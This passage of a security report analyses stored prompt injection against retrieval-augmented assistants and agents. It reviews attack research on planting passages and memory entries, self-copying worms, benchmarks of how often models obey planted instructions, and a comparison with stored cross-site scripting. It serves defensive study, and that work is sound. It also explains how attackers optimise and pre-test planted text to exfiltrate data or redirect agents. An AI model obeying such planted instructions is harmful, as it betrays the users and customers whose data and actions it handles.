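The attacker has a single target, the centre of the sample questions' embeddings, regardless of how many questions the sample contains. The passage starts with the attacker's message, which stays fixed, followed by 100 tokens. An algorithm called GASLITE replaces these tokens a few at a time, keeping the changes that bring the passage's embedding closer to the target. The algorithm needs the encoder's internal weights to find promising changes, but many companies use public encoders, whose weights are available to attackers.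 Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine encoders, one of which had more than 300 million downloads.

The test collection held 8.8 million passages. For each of eight subjects, the researchers optimised the planted passages against half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Ten planted passages, about one in 880,000, reached the top ten results for more than half of the unseen questions on six of the nine encoders. The researchers then optimised against 25,000 questions that were not limited to one subject. In this test, a single passage never reached the top ten. A hundred passages reached it for between 5 and 20 per cent of some 7,000 unseen questions on most encoders, or 350 to 1,400 questions. These figures measure only whether a planted passage was retrieved, not what a model did after reading it.

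UniC-RAG, the attack by Geng and colleagues, also targets many subjects at once, but it sorts the chosen questions into groups of similar ones and optimises one text for each group. Standard clustering made some groups much larger than others, and the texts for large groups did badly. In two groups totalling 54 questions, the attack succeeded for only about half. Geng and colleagues therefore wrote a clustering method that keeps the groups about equal. In the standard test, 100 texts covered 500 questions, five each. UniC-RAG is a closer model of stored prompt injection than PoisonedRAG because all its texts contained the same instruction, which told the model to send the user to the attacker's web address.

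The collections ranged from 3.7 million to 47.8 million passages. On average, a planted text reached the context for 93.2 per cent of the questions, and the model passed on the attacker's address for 81.2 per cent. The success rate of over 90 per cent in the paper's abstract applies to the most favourable collection. On Wikipedia, the largest collection, success ranged from 68.2 to 77.0 per cent depending on *k*. When another model rephrased the questions, retrieval in the top five hardly changed on Wikipedia but fell from 84.4 to 68.8 per cent in a collection of web documents.

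In UniC-RAG, 100 texts reached 93 per cent of questions, but in Ben-Tov and Sharif's study the same number reached at most 20 per cent on most encoders. The main reason is probably that UniC-RAG's texts were tested on the questions they had been optimised for, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif tested on questions the attacker had never seen. The encoder may also have contributed. UniC-RAG's standard set-up used Contriever, which Ben-Tov and Sharif found abnormally easy to attack. On that encoder, one planted passage could reach the top ten for every test question on a subject. PoisonedRAG used Contriever too, but its attacker knew the question in advance, and the attack worked about as well on another encoder.

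*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires neither the encoder's weights nor a sample of real questions. The attacker starts with a genuine public document, such as a medical guideline, and has a language model list the facts in it. The model then writes questions that six kinds of user might ask about those facts, from a novice's broad questions to an expert's narrow ones. It rewrites the document with false facts and works some of the questions into the text. A stand-in encoder and a stand-in language model score each draft, and the attacker keeps revising until the scores stop improving.

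MIRAGE needs only one planted document, and Chen and colleagues report that it beat earlier attacks on real questions that weren't used to construct it. But it targets questions about a single source document or a single fact in it. That scope is realistic for an attack on a company wiki. An outsider can't know exactly what employees will type but can safely assume that some will ask about refunds, and MIRAGE's simulated users supply the wording.

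*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that affects arbitrary questions with just five planted passages, but the attacker also tampers with the questions. A compromised browser plug-in or a server between the user and the assistant adds a line to every query containing a question chosen by the attacker. The planted passages begin with that same question, so the search finds them whatever the user asked. The attacker's answer appeared in 89 to 100 per cent of tests across eight models. A comparison attack that planted general-purpose passages and left the queries alone never exceeded 8 per cent.

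In this report's terms, PIDP-Attack combines a reflected injection with a stored one. Someone who can rewrite every query already has considerable control over the assistant, so the result gives little information about an attacker who can only edit a wiki. It does show that the surrounding text matters. For one model and collection, the success rate fell from 97 to 82 per cent when the system retrieved ten passages instead of five, probably because more genuine text diluted the planted passages.

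| Attack | Size of the collection | Planted texts | Queries affected | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts | 5 per question | 91–99% of 100 known questions per collection, with PaLM 2 | The exact question |
| GASLITE, one subject | 8.8 million passages | 10 | Over half of unseen questions on the subject, on 6 of 9 encoders (retrieval only) | The encoder's weights and sample questions |
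| GASLITE, any subject | 8.8 million passages | 100 | 5–20% of unseen questions on most encoders (retrieval only) | The encoder's weights and sample questions |
| UniC-RAG | 3.7 to 47.8 million passages | 100 | 81.2% of 500 chosen questions, on average | The encoder's weights and the chosen questions |
| MIRAGE | Three collections of long specialist documents | 1 | Questions about one document or one fact | A public source document and stand-in models |
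| PIDP-Attack | The three datasets used for PoisonedRAG | 5 | 89–100% of arbitrary questions | The ability to add text to every query |

These attackers could add text to the store but could not read it. They succeeded by predicting what users would ask or, in PIDP-Attack, by changing users' queries.

### How many activations to expect

Three numbers give a rough estimate of how often a planted entry takes effect:

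*Expected activations = N × r × a*

*N* is the number of queries in a period, *r* is the share of them that load the entry into the context, and *a* is the chance of activation each time the model reads it.

Suppose a company's assistant answers 2,000 queries a day, one query in fifty is about refunds, and the assistant retrieves a planted page on refunds for half of those. Then *r* is 1 per cent, and the model reads the page 20 times a day. Suppose also that the model follows the planted instruction 5 per cent of the times it reads the page. This figure is assumed because measured rates vary widely between models. The expected number of activations is 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05, or one a day.

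An average of one a day doesn't mean one every day. If each query is independent of the others, the chance of at least one activation is

*1 − (1 − r × a)^N*

With these numbers it is 1 − 0.9995^2000, or 63 per cent. On the remaining 37 per cent of days, nothing happens.

If the company switches to a model that follows the instruction in only 0.5 per cent of readings, the expected number drops to one activation every ten days, and the chance of at least one on any given day to just under 10 per cent. But the page stays in the knowledge base, so the risk accumulates. Over 30 days the assistant answers 60,000 queries and reads the page 600 times, which gives three expected activations and a 95 per cent chance of at least one. To reduce that 30-day chance to 5 per cent, the company would need a model that follows the instruction about once in 11,700 readings.

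A tenfold improvement in the model therefore delays the problem from today to later this month. One activation may be enough to steal a customer list. Steering many customers to a false website takes many activations, so the improvement removes nine-tenths of that harm.

Because *r* and *a* have equal weight in the formula, making the page come up a tenth as often would have the same effect as using the better model. The type of entry also matters. If every session loads a pinned page, *r* is 100 per cent, and the original 5 per cent chance gives 100 activations a day. A note on a single customer's account loads whenever someone opens that account, and only then. If that happens twice a month, the chance of at least one activation in the month is just under 10 per cent. An attacker who submits 20 leads, each of which an employee asks about once, gets 20 readings, as many as the refunds page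 gets in a day.

### When one reading is like the last

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that readings are independent. The model processes the same text each time, so an injection that fails once may fail on every later reading for the same reason.

In the extreme case, 5 per cent of planted texts always work and the other 95 per cent never do. The average chance per reading is still 5 per cent, and the expected number of activations is still one a day. But the chance that a particular page has taken effect by the end of the first day is 5 per cent instead of 63, and it is still 5 per cent after a year. With the better model, the same kind of split lowers the 30-day chance from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. In a milder case, where half of all texts never work and the other half work in 1 per cent of readings, the average is again 0.5 per cent, but the 30-day chance is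 just under 50 per cent. For any average, differences between texts lower the chance of at least one activation, so the formula's 63 and 95 per cent are upper limits.

Published success rates rarely show which case applies. Zou and colleagues and Geng and colleagues measured the share of different questions on which the attack worked, not how often it worked when a model read the same planted text 600 times. They also lowered the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Geng and colleagues set it to zero, so the same prompt should give the same answer, and repeating it adds almost nothing to the risk.

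In practice, though, the model seldom reads the same page under identical conditions. Employees ask different questions, and the search puts different genuine passages next to the planted one, which can change the outcome, as the dilution in PIDP-Attack suggests. The vendor may also replace the model, so a page that had no effect for six months could start working after an update that nobody connects with it.

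Attackers can also avoid the failures by trying out texts on their own copy of the software and planting only one that works. ReLeak used AI agents to write and test its emails in this way. Or attackers can plant several different texts. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being one that always works, ten give a 40 per cent chance that at least one does. It would be sensible for a company estimating its own risk to work out both extremes and to test many different texts, each repeatedly and with different questions.

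### Entries that copy themselves

An agent that can write to the store can create more planted entries if the instruction also tells it to save a copy elsewhere. A support agent that reads a planted ticket might repeat the text in its summary of the case, in a note on the customer's account and in a help article. The Samy worm spread across MySpace in a similar way, by copying itself into the profiles of people who viewed an infected one.

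The best-known early demonstration with language models is Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented in 2024 and named after the 1988 internet worm. They built test email assistants that used a mailbox as their knowledge store. One received email contained an instruction to repeat its own text in the reply. When the assistant retrieved that email while answering someone else, it copied the text into its answer, which carried it into another mailbox.

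More recent work studies agents that keep notes on their own experience. *Zombie Agents* (2026) examines how injections that reinforce themselves can give lasting control of these "self-evolving" agents. Xu and colleagues list three further attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in an agent's memory to affect what it later retrieves, plans or does. Injected text is easy to copy into memory because the agent routinely writes there, often without anyone approving the entry.

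The exposure formula extends to this case. Suppose an entry remains in place for *L* days before someone deletes it, and each activation creates *w* new copies on average. If *N* is the number of queries per day, one entry produces

*m = L × N × r × a × w*

copies in its lifetime. If *m* is below 1, the copying dies out. At *m* = 0.5, for example, there will be two entries in total on average, counting the original. If *m* is above 1, the number tends to grow, and at *m* = 2 the fifth generation has an average of 32 entries. The refunds page activates once a day. If it stays up for 30 days, *m* reaches 1 when only one activation in 30 creates a copy.

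That threshold is low, but the calculation assumes that every copy gets as many readings as the original. Ten copies of the refunds page in the same index match the same questions, so they mostly load together and add few new readings. They may still make the attack more effective by filling more of the context. In the PIDP-Attack experiments, the success rate on one collection rose from about 30 per cent with one planted passage to over 90 per cent with five, mainly because the search found them more reliably.

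Growth is more likely to continue when each copy reaches new queries, for example when the agent writes the text into other customers' accounts or sends it to other mailboxes. The copying also has to preserve the instruction. An agent that condenses a long ticket into two sentences may drop the instruction or turn it into a harmless remark that the customer's message contained odd text. If the agent can't write to any store or send messages, *w* is zero, and the entry reaches only the queries that load the original.

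## What decides whether the model obeys the entry

The estimate of one activation a day for the refunds page assumed that the model follows the planted instruction 5 per cent of the times it reads the page. Measured rates range from zero to 100 per cent, depending on the model, what the attacker wants, where the software keeps the text, how many attempts the attacker gets and what the testers count as a success.

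### A test in two sessions

Xie and colleagues built XSPI-Bench to test an attack and its effect in separate sessions, whereas most prompt-injection benchmarks put both in one. It has 486 cases set in online shopping, travel and finance. Each starts with an agent in a fresh sandbox, a closed environment where its actions can't affect real systems. The agent has a memory, a folder of files and 14 tools, including email. It receives the attacker's request, which is designed to make it save something. The researchers then end the session, delete the conversation and keep only what the agent stored. In a new session, they give the agent an ordinary request with no attack in it.

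The write rate is the share of attempts in which the agent saved the attacker's material. The incorporation rate is the share of those saved entries that got into the context of the later session, and the activation rate is the share of incorporated entries that achieved the attacker's aim. Multiplied together, they give the share of all attempts that succeeded:

*End-to-end success = write rate × incorporation rate × activation rate*

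The researchers calculated the write and incorporation rates from the sandbox's state and records of the agent's actions. To determine whether an attack had activated, they used a fixed check when the outcome was easy to verify, such as a tool call with particular arguments. They used another language model to judge the rest, and human reviewers agreed with it on over 98 per cent of a sample.

Across five models and three domains, the average write rate was 77.4 per cent, the incorporation rate 86.3 per cent and the activation rate 64.6 per cent. End to end, 41.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. (This differs from the 43 per cent obtained by multiplying the three averages because a product of averages need not equal the average of the products.) In the online-shopping domain, the models' overall success rates came from different combinations of the three rates.

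| Model | Write | Incorporation | Activation | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B have similar totals for opposite reasons. GLM-5.1 saved little more than a third of what the attacker offered, but acted on every saved entry that it later read. Llama-3.1-8B saved nearly everything but acted on only two entries in five. Llama is a small model from 2024, and some of the attacks may have failed only because it got the required tool call wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer model, had the highest end-to-end rate in all three domains.

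### Where the text is kept

Entries that the agent loads at the start of every session always got into the context, while entries it had to look up did so only about 50 per cent of the time. An attacker who can choose between a pinned page and an ordinary one therefore roughly doubles *r*, the share of queries that load the entry, by choosing the pinned page. The gain would be far greater in a large wiki, where the agent could retrieve any of thousands of other pages instead of the attacker's ordinary one.

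In 79.4 per cent of the incorporation failures, the agent hadn't run a search. Attacks such as PoisonedRAG try to make their text rank highly in search results, but that doesn't help if the agent decides when to search and chooses not to.

XSPI-Bench runs the victim's session right after the attacker's, whereas a real entry may wait for months. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a newer cross-session test, put four sessions of unrelated work between the two, using two models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the start, the planted rule was in memory in 60 of 120 tests on one model and 48 of 120 on the other. Four sessions later, each model had lost it in 8 of those tests. Most of the planted rules therefore survived in the agent's memory, and a CRM lead or wiki page stays the same unless somebody edits it.

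### What the attacker wants

XSPI-Bench divides attacks into three kinds by their aim. Attacks on facts, meant to make the agent treat a false claim as true, succeeded end to end in 73.6 per cent of attempts. Attacks on actions, meant to change what the agent does with its tools, succeeded in 35.5 per cent. Attacks on preferences, meant to change how the agent chooses between options so that it favours one supplier, for example, succeeded in 6.8 per cent.

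Xie and colleagues explain the order by how much authority the planted text needs. The agent can accept a false fact as background knowledge, but a planted preference has to displace the agent's existing criteria, which usually come from the user. If the user asks for the cheapest flight and the entry favours a particular airline, the agent can't satisfy both unless that airline is the cheapest. Of all activation failures, 52.7 per cent occurred because the agent kept its original criteria.

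An extra action often doesn't conflict with the user's request. The agent can summarise the account as asked and also send a copy to a stranger. Xie and colleagues note that an agent can meet both the user's aim and the attacker's in one run, which undermines any defence that looks for a conflict between them. The agent in the job-advertisement experiment met both aims when it changed another user's email address.

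The averages hide large differences between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried out 92.6 per cent of the action attacks in online shopping, while GPT-5-mini carried out none in travel. But every attack on facts in travel succeeded against GPT-5-mini, so a company that tested it there only for tool misuse would have thought it safe.

Models also appear less likely to obey an entry that contradicts itself. In another experiment, *MemHarmBench* changed only the field that names the record an entry applies to. When this field conflicted with the rest of the entry, the share of tests in which a later session adopted the planted rule fell from 45 to 25 per cent on one model and from 35 to 20 per cent on the other. But whoever writes the entry can usually fill in this field, so a careful attacker would make it match the rest.

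### False facts and commands

A false fact contains no instruction for the model to reject. If a company's refund period is 30 days and an attacker changes it to 90 in the wiki, an assistant that tells a customer "90 days" is answering from the wiki, as its developers intended. But if the attacker adds an instruction for any assistant reading the page to email the customer list to an outside address, a well-trained model can reject it without knowing anything about refunds, because a reference page is not a legitimate source of instructions.

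Training a model to ignore commands in stored text therefore does little against false facts. To reject the 90-day figure, the model would need other evidence, such as an older policy document or a record of who made the edit. If the store contains only the altered page, even a perfect model will give the wrong answer.

Only the command is a stored prompt injection as defined here; the altered refund period is data poisoning. XSPI-Bench's 41.9 per cent includes both. The unweighted average of its rates for actions and preferences alone is 21 per cent, about half that. PoisonedRAG's results show a similar pattern.

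False facts can still lead to harmful actions if the agent's normal work already includes the harmful step. An agent that pays invoices from supplier records will pay the attacker if someone has changed the account number in the record to the attacker's. Stealing a customer list that way is much harder, because no ordinary task involves sending the list to a stranger. The attacker has to plant a command that gets the model to do something its user didn't ask for.

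### When nobody has to agree to the entry

In XSPI-Bench, the attacker has to persuade the agent to save the text, and the agent's explicit refusals accounted for 71.3 per cent of write failures. A public web form saves text without an agent's agreement, so the benchmark's write rate doesn't apply to CRM forms, support tickets or email.

Leaving out the write rate changes the comparison between models. In online shopping, GLM-5.1 would go from 34.6 per cent to 93 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B from 28.4 per cent to 29 per cent. Much of GLM-5.1's apparent safety came from its low write rate, which doesn't help a company whose web form saves the entries.

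The 93 per cent is probably too high, because it covers only entries that GLM-5.1 had already let through when saving. About four-fifths of the successful attacks on it in online shopping were false facts, and none were preferences. The model may have refused to save the more blatant commands, and might also have ignored them in a customer record. To settle this, researchers would need to put every entry straight into the store and measure the activation rate across all of them.

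### The strongest current models

None of the five models in XSPI-Bench is among the strongest now available. For the strongest models, the main evidence comes from system cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model, and from security companies' benchmarks. These tests generally measure whether a model follows an attack placed in its input, so their results are most comparable to the activation rate.

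Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark of indirect injections. A single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0 per cent. Against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 16.5 per cent of cases, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. It also reports that in some circumstances Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

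Stored entries reach the model indirectly, so its failure rate on indirect injection is more relevant than its rate on direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks but 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, a rate some 75 times as high. GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained, generated the direct attacks. This made the test harder than the one in the GPT-5.5 card a few months earlier, which VentureBeat notes covered only attacks that OpenAI already knew.

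PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares GPT-6 Astra and other recent models on office work. PromptArmor takes tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments, and inserts attacks modelled on ones its researchers have found in real products. The attacks aim at data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. The leaderboard is recent enough to include Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

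| Model | FrontierBreach | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 | 2.5%, Gray Swan's tracker |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 | 2.3%, Gray Swan's tracker |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | 0.2% in one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 | 3.77% per attempt in OpenAI's indirect tests; 20.0% within 15 attempts |
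| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 | 64.7%, Gray Swan's tracker |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 | |

PromptArmor sells services for managing the risks of AI products, so high attack success rates are good for its business. It advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against every provider's leading models, so the attacks were probably selected for strength rather than to represent what a company would face. The margins of error are about what 200 independent trials per model would give, which is too wide to rank the top few models. The true margins are even wider if the trials include repeated runs of the same case. All models ran at medium effort, which limits how long they reason, and some might do better or worse at another setting.

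The FrontierBreach scores are based on five attempts at each case, and a case counts as lost if any attempt succeeds. Averaging the five attempts would give a much lower figure, so the scores in that column aren't directly comparable with single-attempt rates.

The broad order looks sound, because the security company Gray Swan found a similar one. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, as reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, also puts the two Gemini 4 models near 2 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro above 60. The tracker's results cast doubt on PromptArmor's statement that no other known benchmark had succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon.

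A company's choice of model can therefore change its risk by a factor of ten or more. However, these results are little help in predicting whether an agent will repeat false facts, because FrontierBreach tests for theft and sabotage. An agent that repeated a wrong refund period wouldn't count as a failure.

### The same model in different settings

The success rate of attacks on a model depends on where the model is used. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time.

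Safeguards around the model also affect how often attacks succeed. With Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them, according to VentureBeat. A company that connects a model to its own CRM may not get the protections that the developer built for its browser product. It should check whether the figure its supplier quotes was measured with those safeguards.

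### One attempt and many

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one activation also applies to repeated attempts, provided they are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. The formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. For Opus 5, it predicts about 3 per cent within 15 attempts, and the benchmark measured 2.0 per cent.

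The measured rates rise more slowly because, as with repeated readings of a planted page, the attack succeeds early in some cases and keeps failing in others. Even so, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 13 times higher with a hundred attempts than with one.

The success rate that applies to a planted entry depends on how the attacker works. The single-attempt rate fits someone who submits one untested lead that one employee asks about, while the 15-attempt rate is closer for someone who submits 15 different leads. If the attacker has already tested the text on a private copy of the agent, the single-attempt rate badly understates the danger, even though the company sees only one lead.

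In a benchmark, each attempt is often a new or revised attack, but the text on the refunds page stays the same. The repeated-attempt rates are therefore only a rough guide to how likely a stored entry is to succeed over a month.

### What a score of zero means

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. By a common statistical rule of thumb, *n* independent trials without a success are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, which is 2.3 per cent for 129 scenarios. If the rate for the refunds page were 2.3 per cent instead of the assumed 5, we would still expect almost one activation every two days.

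The rule also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which an automatic check replaces the user's approval of each step. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this system, and it succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time. His sample was small, but a true success rate near zero could not plausibly have produced that result.

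Rehberger's attack arranged the material so that reasonable steps by the model led to harm, without telling it to do anything harmful. In much the same way, a changed account number leads a payment agent to pay the wrong person. A model that is very good at recognising commands in stored text can therefore still be vulnerable to attacks that don't contain any.

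## Where the comparison with stored cross-site scripting holds and where it fails

A browser runs a script because it is in a place where HTML allows one, without judging whether its instructions look reasonable. A site that keeps strangers' text out of those places is therefore safe from stored XSS, and web developers have been doing this for a long time. How much their experience helps a company whose assistant reads customer records depends on which parts of the two attacks correspond.

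Each part of a stored XSS attack has a counterpart in stored prompt injection, but some of the counterparts behave very differently.

| Part of the attack | Stored XSS | Stored prompt injection | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | The site's database | A wiki, document index, ticket system or CRM | Close |
| Planted content | A script in HTML | Sentences in ordinary language | Poor |
| Interpreter | The visitor's browser | The language model | Poor |
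| Victim | Anyone who opens the page | Anyone whose request loads the entry | Close, but the entry may never load |
| Borrowed authority | The visitor's login on that site | The user's access, or the agent's own | Close, but an agent's access may span several systems |
| Way out for data | A request from the browser to the attacker's server | A link or image in the answer, or a tool call such as an email | Close |

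### Store, victim, authority and exit

In both attacks, the attacker plants the content once and needs to do nothing more. According to PortSwigger's *Cross-site scripting (stored)*, stored flaws are typically more serious than reflected ones, partly because the attacker doesn't need a separate way of reaching each victim. An attacker who plants a wiki page doesn't need one either, because colleagues load the page by asking their own questions. PortSwigger also lists email as an entry point, since a webmail site may display a message that contains a script. ReLeak's instructions also reached Copilot by email.

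One entry can affect many people, and the person who triggers it isn't always the one harmed. When a support employee's browser runs the script, or their assistant follows the instruction, the stolen records may belong to customers.

The comparison also holds well for borrowed authority. A script stored on a shop's page can act on the site as the logged-in visitor, and an agent that follows instructions planted in a lead can act in the CRM as the salesperson. The script can do whatever the site lets that visitor do, but the agent can do only what its tools allow. An agent that can only read leads can't delete them, even if the salesperson can.

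Stored prompt injection can use an old cross-site scripting technique to get data out. *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses* (Grossman, 2007) describes a script that puts the visitor's cookies in the address of an image. ForcedLeak put the email addresses of sales leads in an image address 18 years later.

### Blind XSS and the customer record

Blind XSS is the closest match for prompt injection through planted customer records and tickets, and two cases from the 2010s could be turned into prompt injections with few changes.

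In The Hacker Blog's *Poisoning the Well*, the security researcher Matthew Bryant describes entering a script as both his first and last name on his account at GoDaddy, a domain registrar. He had forgotten about the scripts when he later phoned customer support to move a domain to another company. The employee had trouble opening his account, and during the call Bryant received two emails from his testing tool showing that the scripts had run in GoDaddy's internal support system. He could have performed any action as that employee. On other calls, GoDaddy's staff had been able to change his account details, transfer domains and delete the account.

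Curry describes a similar case in *Cracking my windshield and earning $10,000 on the Tesla Bug Bounty Program*. In April 2019 he set his Tesla's name to a script, after noticing that the name field accepted very long text. Nothing happened until June, when a rock cracked his windscreen and he asked for a repair through Tesla's app. A support employee opened the car's record on an internal dashboard, and the script ran there. Curry's tool sent him a picture of the page, which showed the car's speed, tyre pressure and whether it was locked. He had tried to open the dashboard himself, but the connection timed out, probably because it was reachable only from Tesla's internal network.

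In both cases a customer filled in an ordinary field, waited without being able to see the system that would read it, and gained an employee's access when the employee did routine work. ForcedLeak and SalesBleed worked the same way. If GoDaddy's staff had used an AI assistant to look up accounts, Bryant could have put an English instruction in a field without needing a flaw in the support page.

### Why a sentence can't be made inert

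Output encoding works because HTML has a fixed grammar. In the body of a page, an opening angle bracket begins a tag. To display the bracket instead, a developer writes a character reference (an ampersand, the letters "lt" and a semicolon). According to Salesforce's developer guide *Secure Coding Cross Site Scripting*, such a reference forces the browser to read the character as data rather than markup. If a site replaces every opening bracket in a comment this way, the comment can't begin a tag, so the developer doesn't have to guess what an attacker will write.

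The rule varies with where the text ends up. OWASP's *Encoding*, from a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, advises developers to find out which interpreter will read the data. Different characters matter inside a block of script, which is where GoDaddy's support page put customers' names. Developers also overlook fields. An older edition of OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* says a few simple rules can "completely defend" against XSS, but another edition warns that any variable a developer leaves out is a potential weakness and that popular frameworks still have gaps. These are failures to apply the rule, which holds for every possible comment when a developer applies it correctly.

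Nobody has found an equivalent of encoding for natural language, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. On a web page, the browser acts on the markup and a person reads the words, so encoding can stop the browser from treating text as markup without changing what the person sees. A language model both interprets the words and acts on them. It has to understand a ticket to summarise it, and once it understands an instruction, it can follow it. Replacing each letter of a ticket with a number, for example, would block an instruction only if the model couldn't decode the ticket, and then it couldn't summarise the ticket either.

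The wording of a sentence also isn't enough to tell whether it is an instruction. "Please send the contract to our new address" in a support ticket is information when an employee asks the agent what the customer wants. It becomes a legitimate task when the employee tells the agent to handle the ticket, and an attack when the sender isn't the customer. By contrast, a shop never needs to run a script from a product review.

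CERT.at argues that filtering software can easily spot a programming language such as Python or SQL and make it inert, but almost any English text can be an instruction to a model. It also asks whether anyone has formally defined how quotation should work for language models.

### Chance, retrieval and paraphrase

Browsers run a working stored script every time someone loads the page, unless a security policy blocks it. This consistency makes repairs easy to check. Tesla released a fix on the day Curry reported the flaw, and he could no longer reproduce the attack. A planted instruction that fails once may still work when a user asks a different question, so a tester can conclude much less from one failed attempt against a model than from one against a website.

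A stored prompt injection is also less certain to load than stored XSS. A product page normally includes its comments, while a wiki entry loads only if the search returns it. This difference matters less for customer records, because a blind XSS payload also has to wait until someone opens the page that contains it. The payload in Bryant's name did not run until an employee opened his account.

Both kinds of uncertainty make the attacker's job harder, but paraphrase makes it easier. A single missing bracket can stop a script from working, and an employee's note that "the customer's name contains some odd code" contains no script at all. But if an assistant condenses a long planted ticket to "the customer wants copies of all replies sent to this address", the summary is still an instruction, and another assistant may act on it.

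Xie and colleagues compare the delay between writing and effect to stored XSS, and the spread of planted text through a system to taint propagation, in which untrusted information flows through a program and becomes dangerous when it reaches a sensitive operation. Tools that track taint label this information when it enters and pass the label on to whatever the program computes from it. For summaries, this is a better model than searching for the attacker's original words. But it is hard to apply precisely, because a model's answer may depend on anything in its context. If the context includes one planted ticket, the tool has to label the whole answer to be safe.

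### Borders between sources

Browsers separate websites through the same-origin policy. According to GCVE's *CWE 79*, an entry in a database of software weaknesses, the policy aims to stop one site from reading or changing the contents of an unrelated one. XSS bypasses the policy because the script comes from the attacked site itself. Within a single site, the browser is therefore no better than a language model at distinguishing one author's text from another's.

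The same-origin policy still limits the damage. A script on a shop's page can misuse the visitor's account at the shop, but it can't read the visitor's bank statement in another tab. In an agent's context, text from the CRM, the mailbox and the wiki forms one sequence, and the agent may have tools for all three. SalesBleed began with a stranger's lead, moved on to existing customers' records and ended in Slack. To confine a planted lead as a browser confines a script, the software would have to restrict the agent's tools according to where the text came from, because the model doesn't keep text from different sources separate.

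### The NCSC's argument and the reply

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that comparisons of this kind are dangerous. He mainly criticises the comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command, but he applies the same reasoning to cross-site scripting.

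David C accepts that the attacks look alike, since in all of them a system treats data as an instruction. But databases and browsers process data differently from instructions, and good defences, such as parametrised queries, enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training a model to give priority to instructions, or marking some text as data, is an attempt to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

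David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its access. CERT.at's post gives a human example. A chief executive forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with a vague request to handle it, wanting the secretary to check whether it was genuine. The secretary did what the email asked. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

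Next-token prediction doesn't prove that the flaw is unfixable, because it doesn't determine how reliably training can teach a model to ignore instructions in stored data. The strongest models now ignore such instructions far more often than older ones do. David C presents his conclusion as a strong possibility, which seems right. The evidence so far supports a falling failure rate, but Rehberger's success against Claude Code's Auto Mode shows that protection isn't guaranteed.

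Researchers who build the separation into the surrounding system have a better reply. The model doesn't have to tell data from instructions if ordinary software, which the stored text can't influence, decides which actions are possible. David C cites such work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, and he recommends these safeguards himself. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the safeguards amount to a fix than about what to build.

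The NCSC's view is stronger on that question. If the software prevents an agent from sending email after it has read a stranger's lead, the lead can't cause an email, however persuasive it is. That guarantee is as firm as any in web security. But the lead can still make the agent write a misleading summary for the salesperson. Output encoding stops a comment from running as code in the browser and still shows it faithfully to the reader. Separation in the system can stop the lead from triggering the actions it covers, but it can't make the model's account of the text reliable.

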